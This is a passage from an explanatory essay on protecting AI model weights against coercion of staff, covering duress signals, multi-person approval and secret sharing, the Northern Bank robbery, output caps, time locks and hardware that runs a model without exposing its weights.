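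In the voting scheme that Juels and his co-authors propose, each voter receives a secret credential at registration. A voter under threat hands over a fake credential and votes with the real one in private. The attacker can cast a ballot with the fake, and the system publishes it in encrypted form like any other. During the count, officials compare the encrypted credentials with an encrypted list of valid ones and drop the fakes without learning whose they were. The attacker can see how many ballots had bad credentials, but can't link them to anyone as long as other people have also cast some.

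Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, use a two-part definition. A coerced voter must have a strategy that almost always achieves what the voter wants, and the coercer must be nearly unable to detect it. One way to write the second part is

P(coercer concludes "obeyed" | voter obeyed) − P(coercer concludes "obeyed" | voter disobeyed) ≤ *δ*,

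where a *δ* of 0 means that the coercer learns nothing and a *δ* of 1 means that the coercer can always tell.

Some of the voting scheme's assumptions hold for a guarded building. The scheme needs trustworthy registration, which a company can provide by issuing duress codes privately before any threat arises. But voters also need an anonymous channel for casting their real ballots, whereas the attacker knows who the guard is and may be standing beside them. A voter can also cast another ballot later, while a guard cannot undo opening a door. Most importantly, each vote is hidden in the total that officials announce after the election, whereas the attacker sees immediately whether a door has opened. A guard can therefore raise the alarm secretly, but cannot keep the attacker out without the attacker noticing.

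A remote approval is closer to a vote. If requests normally wait a day and need other people's consent, the attacker can't immediately tell a sham approval from a real one. Unlike with a vote, though, the attacker will find out when the weights don't arrive.

Qiao and her co-authors also prove that a large class of voting schemes, including all the well-known designs, cannot resist last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities already share a secret. A scheme called Loki relied instead on each voter's private record of earlier votes, but the researchers found that a coercer could guess this record, especially early in an election. The proof covers only voting, but it supports the common-sense view that a guard can't improvise a reliable duress signal while under threat.

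### Detecting stress automatically

All the signals so far, except a missed check-in, require a frightened person to remember something and do it convincingly. Gupta and Gao tried to remove that requirement in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010). Their system generates a cryptographic key from a person's voice and from how well their skin conducts electricity, which changes quickly under stress. A frightened user therefore gets a useless key instead of the right one that they would get when calm. Gupta and Gao hoped that attackers who knew this would see no point in making threats.

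Forty-three students aged 18 to 30 took part. Four became nervous and pulled off their sensors, and the other 39 finished. In the first experiment, the students watched pleasant pictures and then a horror film, with a fake heartbeat speeding up in the background. In the second, a researcher warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and lose all the data, then left them typing alone. The computer restarted after three minutes whatever they did, and the researcher came back and accused them of pressing the key. Some apologised, and some falsely confessed.

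Gupta and Gao counted a false positive when the system accepted a stressed user or an impostor, and a false negative when it refused a calm, legitimate user. In the second experiment, skin conductance alone gave 3.2 per cent false positives and 2.2 per cent false negatives at one of the better settings. With voice added, false positives were 6 to 15 per cent at most settings and reached 22 per cent at some, while false negatives stayed between 0 and 4.5 per cent.

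These are decent results for a first attempt, but being accused of breaking a computer is much less frightening than a death threat. Gupta and Gao tested the students in a quiet, air-conditioned room, did not retest them on another day, and did not test other strong emotions. They acknowledge that skin lotion can alter the readings and that an attacker might give the victim a sedative. Even with a false-negative rate of 2.2 per cent, the system would refuse about four of every 200 legitimate logins. It would probably refuse more during a serious outage, when engineers are under stress and most need to get in.

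A system like this also prevents the victim from complying, and Gupta and Gao admit that it could be dangerous if the attacker did not know about it. Using the same measurement to trigger a silent alarm instead would avoid that problem. In a follow-up paper, *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (2012), Gupta, Ding and Gao found involuntary changes in skin conductance among people coerced into helping with someone else's login. A key-holder whom an attacker has told to approve a request is in roughly the same position.

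*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) describes another approach, in which the secret is a pattern that people learn without being aware of it. They can't reveal a secret they don't consciously know, but an attacker could presumably still force them to use it.

### What happened at cash machines

In 2009 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to find out whether emergency PINs and alarm buttons at cash machines were worth their cost. The commission's staff found that no bank had ever put an emergency PIN into service, so nobody could measure whether it worked. Alarm buttons were rare. The only manufacturer the staff identified had sold enough in 18 years to equip about 2,000 of the country's roughly 400,000 machines, and some banks had since removed them.

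The report therefore rests on opinions and a few local experiences. Banks feared that customers would fumble the code and provoke the robber. Bank of America pointed out that some of its customers' PINs had up to 12 digits, which few people could reverse under threat. The staff found no evidence for or against this danger. They also noted that police reach only about a quarter of reported robberies within five minutes. Zingher was still arguing with the industry years later. According to Police Magazine, he compared its position to saying that the technology should save no one if it can't save everyone.

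Some of these objections are weaker for AI companies. Research cited in the report suggests that most robbers strike after the customer has withdrawn the money, too late for a duress PIN to help, but someone coercing a key-holder has to do it before the login. A company can also drill a few dozen key-holders in using a duress code, which no bank could do with millions of customers. But practice may not be enough, and the staff knew of no careful study of how victims behave when such a system is available.

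False alarms were a more definite problem. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo put emergency buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. In less than six months the buttons produced 500 alarms, all false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. If the alarms were independent, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such alarms that would be real is about 0.6 per cent.

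Wells Fargo didn't explain what had caused the alarms. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, most people who pressed the button on the one outdoor machine thought it would call customer service. The Oakland manufacturer later changed its button to work only after a customer inserted a card, and said this greatly reduced false alarms. We can't infer much about a button under a guard's desk from one that any passer-by can press. But duress codes also cause false alarms. The report cites a warning from the alarm industry that householders easily confuse the duress code with the normal one, and think they have switched off the system while armed police are on their way.

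### Why responders discount alarms

Even a very reliable duress code will produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. Suppose 200 people at a site each enter a code four times a day, 250 days a year, which makes 200,000 entries. Someone enters the duress code by mistake once in every 10,000 entries, so there are 20 false alarms a year. An attacker threatens somebody at the site once every 20 years on average, and the victim manages to signal 60 per cent of the time, which gives 0.03 genuine alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is

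0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 20) ≈ 0.15 per cent,

or about one in 670. These inputs are invented, but the table shows that the answer stays low even if people make far fewer mistakes.

| Mistakes | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 entries | 20 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 entries | 2 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 entries | 0.2 | 13% |

Police with other emergencies to attend will understandably give such an alarm low priority, but a developer should weigh the expense of responding against the cost of a theft. If sending responders costs $5,000 and they would stop the theft, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as a theft would cost more than about $3.3 million. That is less than a twentieth of RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4. Keeping responders alert after dozens of false alarms is harder than justifying the expense.

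It is safer to check an alarm by looking for a second sign of a threat than by ringing the person to ask whether they are all right, because the attacker may be listening. If an unplanned visitor appeared in the entry log in 80 per cent of genuine cases and 1 per cent of false ones, finding one would raise the chance of a real threat from 0.15 per cent to about 11 per cent. A developer could also have the system automatically put that person's requests on hold. Nobody would then have to decide whether to believe the alarm, and if it were false, somebody would lose a few hours' work.

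### What the standards require

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, does not require duress alarms or mention panic buttons, duress codes or what staff should do when someone threatens them. Thiergart and colleagues may mean to add these later, since the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company could add a duress PIN quite quickly. The draft also leaves the details of site security to the US rules for secret intelligence rooms, and those of staff safeguards to a separate document.

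The draft bans wireless devices from the rooms that hold the weights. This rules out portable panic buttons and most phones, so any panic button there would have to be wired in. The draft also calls for suspending people's access when signs of an insider threat emerge. A duress signal could trigger the same suspension, but the draft does not list it as a reason for one.

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and reproduces about 40 of them. These include approval by two people, interlocking doors and a programme against insider threats, but no duress alarm. In nuclear power plants, the second staffed alarm station partly serves the same purpose as a duress alarm.

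NIST has also drafted guidance for AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the draft covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and personnel to a related initiative. Duress alarms would fit best in that initiative. The draft recommends keeping a human in the loop for critical operations such as putting a model into production, which would give an attacker one more person to threaten.

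## The case for requiring several people to approve

Unlike a duress signal, a rule that several people must approve an action does not depend on help arriving in time.

People who favour requiring several approvals assume that any key-holder will give in to coercion. Even if an engineer held at gunpoint does everything the gunman asks, the weights can't be moved until someone else approves. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was an early public argument for doing this at AI companies. It compared the control to a vault that needs two people with two keys to open, and pointed out that food, medical and financial firms already have similar rules.

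### Presence, approval and split keys

People use "two-person control" for at least three different things, which fail in different ways.

Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with a protected asset. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons, and requires at least two authorised people who can each recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who knows nothing about servers would not count as the second person for an engineer working on one. The rule is good at stopping a lone traitor, because there is always a witness. It is much weaker against armed raiders, who can threaten both people at once because they are in the same room.

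Multi-party authorisation in software requires several people to consent to an action, but they don't have to be physically present. They can be in different cities, so a raid on one building won't necessarily capture them all. But the protection depends on how well the software enforces the rule. RAND warns that nobody should be able to bypass it by forcing a change through, opening the files directly or exploiting a known flaw.

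The third method splits a cryptographic key into shares, so that the key does not exist in usable form until enough holders combine their shares. An administrator cannot waive this requirement by changing a setting. However, the shares work equally well for a thief and an honest engineer, and nobody has to give a reason for combining them. Once the holders have rebuilt the key, whoever controls the machine they used can copy it, unless the hardware is built to prevent this. Splitting a key also does little to protect the weights of a model that is answering queries, since the system has already decrypted them.

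### Splitting a secret with a line

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the best-known method of splitting a secret in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines can pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

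*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Each person receives a different point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). If the first and third people combine their points, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. The secret is therefore 10 − 3 = 7.

A coercer who has only one share, the point (1, 10), doesn't know the slope. The secret would be 7 if the slope were 3, 2 if it were 8, and 9 if it were 1. With ordinary numbers, the point might still make some secrets more plausible than others. Real systems avoid this by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible secret exactly as likely as it was before the coercer got the share.

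To require *k* people instead of two, the scheme uses a curve with more terms,

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any *k* points determine the curve, and *k* − 1 points reveal nothing about *s*. A developer would split the short key that decrypts the weights, not the terabytes of weights, so each share could fit on a smartcard.

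A coercer could collect shares one at a time over several months. To prevent this, the developer can occasionally issue new shares of the same secret, using a new random slope. If the new line is *y* = 7 + 5*x*, the second person's point becomes (2, 17). Someone who combined it with the old point (1, 10) would calculate a slope of 7 and a secret of 3 instead of 7. The holders have to destroy their old shares, because two old ones would still reveal the secret.

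### The chance of coercing a quorum

A rule that any *k* out of *n* people can approve is called a *k*-of-*n* quorum. If a coercer has a probability *p* of controlling each person, independently of the others, the probability of controlling at least *k* of them is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

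If a coercer has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each person in a 3-of-5 quorum, the chance of controlling exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances of controlling four or all five brings the total to about 0.9 per cent. With a single key-holder it would be 10 per cent, so the quorum cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 12.

But coercion is often not independent. All five people might work in the same office, report to the same executive or attend the same conference. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one event captures everybody, the total becomes

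0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 2.8 per cent.

The shared event now makes up about 70 per cent of the risk. Moving to a 5-of-9 quorum would lower the total risk only to 2.1 per cent, and no quorum could bring it below 2 per cent. Keeping the same five people and halving the chance of the shared event would lower the total to 1.8 per cent.

The table compares several quorums using the same invented coercion figures. The last column assumes each person is unavailable 20 per cent of the time because they are asleep, ill, travelling or on leave.

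| Approvals needed | Quorum coerced, people independent | With a 2% shared event | Too few people available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 2% |

Requiring four approvals out of five instead of three reduces the total risk from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent, but the developer would be unable to get enough approvals about a quarter of the time, up from 6 per cent. People who can't get approval during an outage will look for a way round the rule or ask for an exception. The 5-of-9 quorum has a lower total risk than 3-of-5 and would fail to get enough approvals less often, but nine people would then be worth threatening, and their families might need protection too.

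### Reducing the shared risk

Keeping approvers far apart is the most obvious way to stop one event from capturing a quorum. If three approvals are enough, no building should regularly hold more than two approvers. A 3-of-5 scheme could place two approvers in each of two cities and one in a third. A raid on any one site would then capture at most two approvers, and closing any one site would still leave the three needed to approve.

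The approvers may also need different employers. Someone who threatens a chief executive could make them send the same instruction to every employee on the list, wherever those employees live. An approver at another organisation would be harder to pressure this way, unless both organisations had to obey the same court. RAND's levels forbid giving third parties access to the weights, but an outsider could be allowed to refuse requests without being able to open any files.

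Secrecy helps because a coercer has to know whom to threaten. At SL4, RAND wants developers to treat details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, which could include the approvers' names. Those names are hard to hide from colleagues who make requests every week. A developer could instead have the system choose an approver at random after each request. If 20 people are eligible and a coercer controls the person making the request and one other, the system has a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5 per cent, of picking the second victim. This benefit shrinks if the system chooses again whenever someone doesn't answer, since each new choice gives the coercer another chance.

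All these figures assume that an approver who is not under threat will refuse a bad request. In practice, a coerced engineer can give a plausible reason, and a busy colleague may approve it without asking questions. If each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of being coerced, and would otherwise approve half of such requests, the chance that a given colleague approves is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent.

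The second approval then reduces the coercer's chance of success by less than half, when it was supposed to reduce it by nine-tenths.

Approvers will probably pay less attention as requests become more common, much as responders discount alarms that are nearly always false. Cutting the number of requests may therefore help more than adding another approver. RAND suggests interfaces that let researchers train or study a model without being able to read all its weights. If most work goes through these, requests to copy the whole model become rare enough to justify a phone call and close questioning.

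### What RAND and the SL5 draft require

RAND introduces these rules gradually. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any full copy of the weights. They must approve each occasion separately and set the number of copies in advance. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Requiring an executive's approval adds a check, but it also lets a coercer identify at least one person to threaten by job title.

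At SL4, one or two people should not be able to physically reach the machines that hold the weights without further approval or validation. This goes beyond ordinary two-person integrity because both people might be working for the attacker. It would help whether they were conspiring or acting under threat.

SL4 also delays changes to the code that controls access to the weights. At least 24 hours must pass between someone proposing a change and the system accepting it, so that several people can see it and block it. RAND includes the delay because an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The delay would also make it harder to coerce several employees by holding their families hostage, because the attacker would have to keep the families hidden for another day.

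At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, and there is no way to recover a lost key. Having no key recovery means a coercer can't get a replacement key by threatening the help desk. But it also means that if three people in a 3-of-5 scheme lose their shares, nobody can ever decrypt the data again. RAND accepts this kind of loss at SL5, where it puts the security of the weights well ahead of their availability.

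The SL5 Task Force's draft similarly combines two people in the room with two approvals for important operations. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the people authorising an operation on the weights to be a custodian, someone with the highest of their five levels of vetting. A developer could enforce this through an approval system or by splitting a key. One of their reasons is that private companies cannot vet staff thoroughly enough to rely on any one person. That argument also applies to coercion, arguably more strongly, because even perfect vetting would not stop someone from threatening a custodian's children.

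Requiring one approver to be a custodian probably makes approvals more careful, but it also gives a coercer fewer people to choose from. If a company had four custodians and 50 other staff who could give the second approval, any plot would have to include one of the four custodians. The draft doesn't require the two approvers to be in different places. For work inside a sealed Red Zone they would normally be together, so one group of raiders could capture both.

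In its notes on dual authorisation, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. If the rota stayed private, rotation would also make it harder for a coercer to know whose family to threaten. NIST also cautions that dual authorisation can be risky when public safety depends on an immediate response. Copying weights is rarely that urgent, but shutting down a malfunctioning model might be. A developer could sensibly let one person stop a system or revoke access, but require several to release anything.

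### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic had turned its 2023 proposal into a working system by May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic said this made it less likely that a single compromised account would expose the weights. It also listed "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the attack methods it had considered.

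Anthropic's security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The version of its policy in force at the time defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition put every engineer who could use the approval system out of scope, whether they acted willingly or under threat.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar arrangement. A service called AccessManager sends each request to approvers set by company policy. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from several people, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. Changes to the code that runs the research infrastructure also need more than one approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, along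 with encryption and detailed logs.

These descriptions are too general to show how well the controls would withstand coercion. Neither company says whether the approvers work in the same office or how often they reject requests. OpenAI allows exceptions to its security rules if other controls compensate for them, because research needs change quickly. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses in its system. Some are probably unavoidable, but an attacker who learns of one may need to coerce only the person who can use it.

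*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) is a security commentator's review of a 186-page document from the company. According to the review, Anthropic lists two-party approval for access to weights as one of ten controls, but has blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has important gaps.

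Both companies also use AI in work that involves approvals. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest which permissions a user should request, with people checking its suggestions. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, particularly in less sensitive files. An AI reviewer has no family to threaten and doesn't get bored by repetitive requests. But a coerced engineer might be able to deceive it, and someone at the company controls how it works, so it seems better as an extra check than as a replacement for a human approver.

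### The internet's root key and nuclear missiles

One of the best-documented quorums protects the root zone, the directory at the top of the internet's naming system. A cryptographic key lets computers verify that the directory is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, ICANN staff and volunteers from several countries gather at one of the sites to use the key, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony online.

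Seven volunteers are assigned to each site, and three of them must take part. The smartcards that activate the hardware stay in locked boxes inside a safe, and the volunteers carry the metal keys to the boxes. Different staff members control the safes and the room. Someone who kidnapped three volunteers at home would get three box keys but would still need several employees to let them in. Under the design ICANN adopted in 2010, seven other volunteers hold shares of a key to the backup, and five of them must combine their shares to rebuild that key.

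ICANN publishes the volunteers' names, giving up secrecy in return for public trust. It relies instead on distance, separate employers and the fact that volunteers can do nothing useful from home. The ceremony brings a quorum together in one room, but the site is guarded and an audience watches.

The arrangement has sometimes been inconvenient. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe failed. Two months later, the pandemic prevented volunteers from travelling. Some sent their keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident bags and watched the ceremony by video, and the staff signed enough material to last nine months instead of the usual three. This was sensible, but it meant that one organisation's employees held most of the quorum's physical keys for a day.

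There is no public record of anyone trying to coerce a quorum of these volunteers, so the ceremonies are better evidence about whether such a system is practical than about whether it can resist threats. Ceremonies like these also suit some kinds of AI work better than others. A developer could hold one each time it copied a model to a new data centre, but not each time an engineer needed to fix a server.

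Launching an American Minuteman missile normally takes two crews in underground capsules miles apart. In each capsule, two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both. If an attacker took control of one capsule, both officers inside might obey, but the other crew would still be out of reach.

### The Northern Bank robbery

A robbery in Belfast in December 2004 is the best-known example of criminals defeating this kind of control by coercing two people at once. On a Sunday evening, armed men, some posing as police officers, went to the homes of two Northern Bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. The gang held Ward's family in their house and took McMullan's wife elsewhere. They told the two men to go to work at the bank's headquarters the next day and behave normally.

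Both men did as they were told. They worked through Monday alongside colleagues, and between them they had the access needed to get cash out of the vault. Early that evening, Ward walked out with about £1 million in a bag and handed it over near a bus stop, apparently as a test. The gang then sent a van, which made two trips. In total, the gang stole about £26.5 million, and the hostages survived. Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part in the plot, but a court acquitted him in 2008.

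Involving two officials made the crime harder, because the gang had to control and watch two households at the same time for about a day, with a risk that a neighbour or relative would notice. But nobody outside the gang's reach had to agree before the money left. The two men lived a short drive apart and worked the same shift in the same building, so in terms of the earlier calculation they were close to being a single target.

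The bank withdrew its existing notes and issued new ones in different colours, which made much of the stolen cash harder to spend. A developer has no similar way to limit its loss if its weights are stolen, so it has more reason than a bank to involve someone far away.

At the time, Northern Bank belonged to National Australia Bank, headquartered in Melbourne. If an official there had needed to approve any large movement of cash, the gang would have had to deceive that official or threaten a third family, this one in Australia. The official might also have been asleep, since seven in the evening in Belfast was six the next morning in Melbourne. A mandatory 24-hour wait would have made the robbery harder still by forcing the gang to hold both families into Tuesday evening.

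However, a distant approver is less likely to notice that something is wrong. A colleague in the room might see that someone is pale or shaking, whereas an official in Melbourne would see a form with a plausible explanation. Distant approval works better if the approver also has independent information, such as a schedule of planned transfers, and refuses anything that isn't on it. Requiring more approvers also makes a coercer more likely to be caught. If each of three victims had a 60 per cent chance of sending a duress signal, at least one would succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

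One control in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, which should stop an engineer held at home from logging in there. Restricting where people can approve requests would not have helped much in Belfast, because Ward and McMullan's captors sent them to the office.

Separate locations are also a weaker defence against a coercer who doesn't need to hold anyone. A gang that takes hostages needs people, vehicles and a hiding place near every approver, so three approvers on three continents would probably defeat most criminals. But a coercer can threaten an approver anywhere by sending a photograph of their child outside school. The most capable states already have agents in many countries and might have months to identify the approvers. A distributed quorum would make such a state's operation slower and easier to discover, which is a substantial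 benefit, but the state could still coerce all three approvers into releasing the weights.

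## The case for leaving nobody on site able to release the weights

Adding approvers does not help against someone who can coerce all of them. The alternative is to build the system so that the people a coercer can reach cannot release the weights, whatever they agree to do.

American banks reached the same conclusion in the 1870s. Robbers had learned to get around combination locks by going to the cashier's house at night and threatening him until he opened the vault. Banks responded with time locks, which kept the vault shut until morning even if the cashier entered the right combination.

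People who want nobody on site to be able to release AI weights argue that courage, vetting and duress codes all fail some of the time, so an attacker's order is safe only if nobody present can carry it out. Even if a guard opened the door and an engineer logged in, the attacker would not get a copy. This is more realistic for weights than for most secrets because weights are so large, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason.

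The claim applies only to people on site. Someone elsewhere, such as whoever signs the machines' firmware, can usually still change what the machines do.

### A device that runs the model but cannot output it

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key internally and is built never to output it. Banks use HSMs to check PINs, and ICANN keeps the internet's root key in them. The operator sends a message and gets back a signature, so someone who threatens the operator can obtain false signatures but not the key. Most HSMs do allow an encrypted backup through which the key could be obtained, but a quorum can protect that backup.

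RAND wants developers to build the same kind of device for a whole model. The weights themselves, not just the key that decrypts them, would exist only inside it. The device would answer prompts and allow some further training, but it would have no function for outputting the weights. Hardware would enforce these limits, because software checks alone might fail, and a sealed case would protect the device from physical attack. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals and expects every production copy to run this way, including copies on customers' premises.

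Raiders could still force an engineer to make the device answer their questions for as long as they held the building. Over a longer period, someone coercing an engineer could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, which would probably be weaker than the original. RAND acknowledges that the device does not prevent abuse of the permitted interface.

Further training is harder to make safe than answering questions, because an engineer free to choose any training method could gradually work out the weights from the results. The device must therefore restrict both the kind and amount of training. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem in which individually harmless operations on today's AI accelerators, the chips that run models, can leak data when combined. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved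 order. Alternatively, a developer could permit only large blocks of operations it has checked in advance. This needs no help from the chipmaker but may make the software harder to write.

Scale is another obstacle. A two-terabyte model is about 60 billion times larger than the 256-bit key an ordinary HSM might protect. The device also has to do a vast amount of arithmetic, and a large model needs many chips that constantly exchange data. In 2024 RAND knew of no implementation, and it left open whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another. Copying would help a developer meet rising demand, but it would also let a coercer obtain the weights by getting their own device accepted as genuine.

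The developer also has to get the weights into the device. If it can't train a model inside such devices, RAND proposes that it train on a completely isolated network, load the finished weights into devices there, and let no other storage device leave. Attackers would still have a reason to threaten that network's staff.

### Limits on how much data can leave

Until such a device exists, a developer can limit how fast data leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce this output cap, for example through cables that cannot carry more data even if someone threatens an engineer.

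The time needed to send out a full copy is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate. RAND's example for SL4 is 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, which gives

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years.

For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. For the isolated networks at SL5, RAND sets a fixed limit of 50 gigabytes a month across all forms of communication, including discs and paper. At that rate, moving two terabytes out would take 40 months.

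| RAND's limit | Time to send out 2 TB | Time if a tenth of the data is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | About 570 years | 57 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month, one researcher | 167 years | 17 years |
| SL3: 1 GB a month each, 50 researchers | 40 months | 4 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 40 months | 4 months |

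For a two-terabyte model, fifty gigabytes a month is 30 per cent of the model each year, six times the SL4 rate. The monthly limit is stricter than the SL4 limit only for models larger than 12 terabytes. SL5 keeps the controls from SL4, so the network would still have the lower cap, and the looser one would mainly affect discs that people carry out by hand.

Individual allowances also protect less if a coercer can threaten many people. RAND suggests giving approved researchers a gigabyte a month each, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One coerced researcher would need 167 years to send out the model, but 50 together would need only 40 months. Similarly, if 20 sites each held a copy and could send out 5 per cent of it a year, someone who controlled them all could take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model within a year. A cap therefore has to limit the total data leaving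 all copies combined.

Compression shortens all these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows, so caps need a wide margin. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their files. The last column of the table reflects this advice.

The margin matters because a cap mostly works by giving people time to notice a theft. If somebody has a probability *q* of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability

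(1 − *q*)ᵀ.

If *q*, the daily chance of noticing the theft, is 0.5 per cent, a thief who needs 40 months succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time, while one who needs four months succeeds 54 per cent of the time. The analyst who is supposed to notice may also be under threat. In that case, a cap of 5 per cent a year is safer because it relies much less on the analyst.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, which it described as more experimental than its other controls. It gave no figure. Setting the limits had forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside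 connection. Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical cap, but leave its size as an open question.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Public chatbots are the hard case. As a rough calculation, if 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out a terabyte a day, but the SL4 cap on a two-terabyte model allows only 274 megabytes, enough for about 27,000 people. A popular model runs as many copies, and each could have its own allowance, but a coercer could then combine what leaked from several of them.

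*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to reduce the conflict. A developer could compress the model's answers and tighten the cap, because text is easier to compress than weights. It could also keep its most capable model behind a very strict limit and have it only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user. Ten yes-or-no answers take up ten bits. Users would presumably get somewhat lower quality replies. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no public service on their SL5 network, which they intend mainly for models that a company uses internally to automate its own research.

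### Delays that nobody on site can waive

A time lock delays an action so that other people have a chance to stop it. RAND says that at SL3, security staff should review every sensitive action before it takes effect. At SL4, it adds a 24-hour wait for changes to the code that controls access.

Delay works best against coercion that is hard to hide. Suppose a neighbour, school or employer has a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing that a kidnapped family is missing. The chance that somebody notices is 71 per cent over 24 hours and 97.5 per cent over 72. A blackmail victim, however, goes home and behaves normally during the delay, so it helps only if a reviewer has some reason to doubt the request.

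The delay also has to be protected from coercion. RAND describes its 24-hour rule as a software limitation, so an attacker might demand that an administrator shorten the wait. One remedy is to have any change to the delay take effect only after the existing delay has passed.

Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict what people can do inside a "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network where the most sensitive models run. They would ban interactive programming there and require staff to test and sign all code before it entered. A researcher captured in the room could not write and run a new program to copy the files. The raiders would have needed to coerce the person who signs the code before the raid began.

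### When the thieves take the machine

An output cap does not stop someone from walking out with the storage. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the thieves in the Chicago raid took the servers. RAND wants removable media at SL5 to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, but that limit mainly restricts staff, and raiders can take whatever is in the rack.

Encryption helps a great deal, because stolen drives are useless without the key. But a bandwidth cap that protects the weights doesn't protect the key. Over a connection capped at 25 kilobits per second, a two-terabyte model takes 20 years to send, while a 256-bit key takes about a hundredth of a second. The developer therefore has to keep the key where nobody at the site can read it.

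The machine still has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing means doing this in an isolated part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's administrator can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on one recent generation of chips. In a step called attestation, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result so that someone elsewhere can check it before trusting the machine. The graphics processor (GPU) releases its session keys only if the check succeeds. The weights then stay protected in the processors and on the links between them.

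This is good protection against an administrator who is forced to log in, but much weaker if a guard has let in an attacker with specialist equipment. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise how a model is laid out in memory, warns that physical access can still expose readable weights in a GPU's memory even when confidential computing is switched on.

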